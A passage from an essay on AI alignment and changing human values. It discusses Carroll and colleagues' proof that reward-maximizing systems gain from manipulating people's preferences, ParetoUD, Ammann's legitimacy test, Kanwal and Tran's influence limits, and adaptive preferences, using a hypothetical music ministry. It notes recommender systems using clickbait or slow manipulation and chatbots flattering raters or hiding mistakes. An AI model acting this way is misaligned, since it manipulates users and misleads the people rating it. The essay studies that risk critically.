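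Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem. A system that looks only one step ahead can't carry out slow manipulation, but it will use clickbait because it ignores the trust it loses later. A system that plans far ahead will avoid clickbait, but it has more reason to give up reward now in order to change people. If an influence lowers reward by 100 points once and then adds one point at every step, it makes up the loss after 100 steps. For simple cases with two possible sets of standards and an irreversible change between them, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system maximizing real-time reward will always make such a change if it plans far enough ahead.

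Their own proposal, ParetoUD, lets the system do only what is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of standards the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it must pick one for which no other passing policy is better by some standards and worse by none. Suppose that doing nothing about music schools scores 5 by both the old standards and the new. Reopening every school scores 8 by the old and 3 by the new, so it fails. Offering free lessons to anyone who asks scores 6 by the old and 5 by the new, so it passes. The system may do less when people could change in more ways. If they could also come to resent paying for the lessons and score them at 4, for example, the lessons would fail too.

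Kanwal and Tran are right that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Their claim that inaction always satisfies it is too strong, because inaction fails whenever something like the free lessons is available.

Because $\theta$ includes beliefs, under the formalism informing people also counts as influencing them. If the ministry's system truthfully told people how good machine music had become, and their rating fell from 8 to 6, that would count as influence just as a lie with the same effect would. A rule against all influence would therefore keep people ignorant of facts that could change their ratings.

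The examples are deliberately simple, and they prove only that each objective can fail, not that it usually will. But current training methods create similar incentives. Carroll and colleagues liken training recommender systems on clicks to optimizing real-time reward, and the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to optimizing final reward. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can score well by flattering them or hiding its mistakes.

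### Judging how the change came about

A designer could judge the process that changed people's values instead of choosing a date. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann (2023) argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. She calls this the Value Change Problem. Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening to it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley becomes obsessed after an algorithm keeps recommending videos about it. Daniel's change is legitimate because he directed it himself and could have stopped at any time. Elsa's is illegitimate, and Finley's is somewhere in between.

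Suppose that, in the country that stopped prizing composition, two points of the three-point fall came from people listening to machine music and talking about it. The other point came from streaming companies hiding human work because machine music cost them less. The ministry might then act on a rating of 4, which accepts the change people directed but not the part the companies engineered. In practice, nobody could divide the fall so neatly, but the ministry could at least investigate the companies.

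Ammann's test is harder to apply if nobody manipulated anyone. Each listener could keep caring about human composers, as Daniel could stop listening to jazz, but none could choose whether machines would compose. When mathematicians openly debate what to reward, as Braverman urges, they direct at least part of the change. A country could do something similar if it could slow or reverse the release of composing programs. If it learned of the programs only when they were already on every phone, people may have changed their minds freely, but they had little say over what prompted the change.

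Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) agree that a system can sometimes aim at informed preferences, because people often change their minds when they learn something. But when the values themselves change, the later preferences may be no better informed or more rational than the earlier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that a system should meet the standards of its role. In their view, a good general assistant admits that it is unsure what a person wants, doesn't pretend to know which of two very different lives is better, and lets the person's values grow without manipulating or restricting them. If a student asked whether to give up composing, the assistant would tell her the truth about jobs and what machines can do, then leave the decision to her.

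This is good guidance for an assistant with one user, but a ministry can't use it to decide how many schools to fund. The standards of a role also change, though perhaps more slowly than people's tastes. Once machines can compose, people may disagree about whether a good music teacher should still make pupils write fugues by hand.

Kanwal and Tran's framework, published in January 2026, is an attempt to build on Carroll's. It tracks beliefs separately from preferences, so it can treat informing people differently from changing what they care about. The system tries to improve a person's well-being while respecting five constraints:

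- It should not set her short-term wants against her deeper commitments.
- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would have gone under some comparison policy.
- The system should not add to the factual errors behind her preferences.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The rule about factual errors would let the ministry's system tell people the truth about machine music, even if their rating fell from 8 to 6. The rule about options is the most practical, because it tells the ministry to keep enough teachers and schools to make a revival possible while nobody knows whether people will want composers again. That costs less than funding schools as if the rating were still 8, and leaves more options open than cutting them to match a rating of 3.

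Looking back has the same weakness as final reward, since Elsa may endorse her time in the cult. The limit on influence is supposed to catch such cases. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance at time $t$ between a person's expected preferences under the system and under the comparison policy, the limit requires

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

$\delta_{\max}$ limits how far a person's preferences can ever move from the comparison, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. The total $B$ also penalizes lasting influence. A permanent change of 0.1 adds up to 10 over 100 steps, while a change of 1 that disappears after five steps adds up to 5. A music teacher who gave pupils a small but lifelong love of composing could therefore exceed the limit, while an advertiser who caused a brief craze might not.

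The result depends heavily on the comparison. Almost any music program would exceed the limit when compared with a world without machine composers, but if the comparison is a world where other companies' programs already compose, each company could claim that its own program changed very little. Carroll's objectives have the same problem when they rely on a comparison with how people would have developed without the system. Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the comparison, the limits and the measure of distance, and they acknowledge that these choices involve moral judgments. Tomašev and colleagues have since extended Kanwal and Tran's approach from single users to whole populations, but only in simulations.

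### Sour grapes

A change in preferences can also be suspect when nobody imposed it. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster uses the story to criticize utilitarianism in *Sour grapes* (1982). He asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if people adjust their wants to what they can get. By that test, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he calls them sour only because he expects never to eat them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls this adjustment of wants adaptive preference formation. His meaning is narrower than von Weizsäcker's, which covers any preference for what people are used to.

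If people stop prizing composition once machines do it better, they may be like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Anyone can still compose, but composers may no longer be able to earn a living, be the best or make something nobody could have had without them. When Lee Sedol could no longer be the best at Go, he gave up competing because he still cared about being the best. Unlike the fox, he never said that what he couldn't have was worthless. A mathematician who had always wanted to be first, but now says that only understanding ever mattered, is more like the fox.

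People might also stop prizing composition because they learned something, such as that moving music doesn't require a suffering genius. Or it might be ordinary cultural change, in which they adopt new tastes from their friends and each generation grows up with different ones. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | Sour grapes | Learning | Cultural change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes most? | People who lost an opportunity | People who received the information, whether or not they lost anything | The young, and people whose friends have changed |
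| What happens if the opportunity returns? | They want it again, though they had said they wouldn't | Little, because the facts are the same | Little, unless fashion changes too |
| What happens if they find out why they changed? | They doubt their new opinion | They keep it | They may shrug, or decide to resist |

Researchers could bring back the opportunity by offering well-paid commissions open only to people. Some composers would return because they value work that is rare or useful, and the commissions would make composing so again. These composers haven't fooled themselves, unlike the fox who calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them. To tell which composers have, researchers would need to ask them beforehand whether they would want such a commission. Those who had fooled themselves would say no and then take one when it was offered.

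Comparing winners with losers also requires care. Suppose that composers lower their rating of composing by four points after machines master it, while listeners who know the same facts lower theirs by one. The extra three points could be sour grapes, but they could also reflect income and standing that composers lost and listeners never had. Researchers should therefore ask how good composing is for someone who gets that income and standing. Composers who have lost both but otherwise value composing as much as before can then still rate it highly.

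All three processes can happen at once. A composer might learn that her skill is less mysterious than she thought and console herself with the thought that fame never mattered, while her children take up other hobbies because their friends do. If she is content with the change, an assistant has no reason to talk her out of it, but a company that put her out of work can't cite her contentment as proof that it did no harm.

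### Where standards of legitimacy come from

A critic can object that judging how values change raises the same problem, because the standards used to judge are values too. Ammann's test gives weight to self-determination, and Kanwal and Tran's constraints give weight to coherence and accurate beliefs. Not everyone has held these values. A medieval bishop might have judged a change in people's values by whether it brought them closer to God, and cared little whether they had directed it themselves. If the values people hold at one time can't be the target of alignment, it is hard to see why their standards for changing values should have more authority.

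We can't settle this by accepting any standard whose holder approves of how they acquired it. After joining the cult, Elsa may sincerely believe that drugs and pressure are a good way to teach people to love jazz. She would then approve of how she acquired her standard, just as Daniel does.

A better answer is that the standards do come from present values, but we can look for ones that people with very different values have reason to accept. A composer who wants music schools and a taxpayer who wants to close them would both lose if a company could secretly change their tastes. John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty suggests another shared reason. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. These reasons won't persuade everyone, because a ruler who is certain of his values and expects to control the machines has little to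 fear from manipulation.

Rules about how values may change also leave much more open than fixing the values would. A rule against hiding who made a piece of music lets people rate human composers at 8, 3 or any other number. The rules could change too, through a procedure like the one for amending a constitution. But people would have to decide to relax a rule against manipulation while it still protected them, because their approval afterwards might be a result of manipulation.
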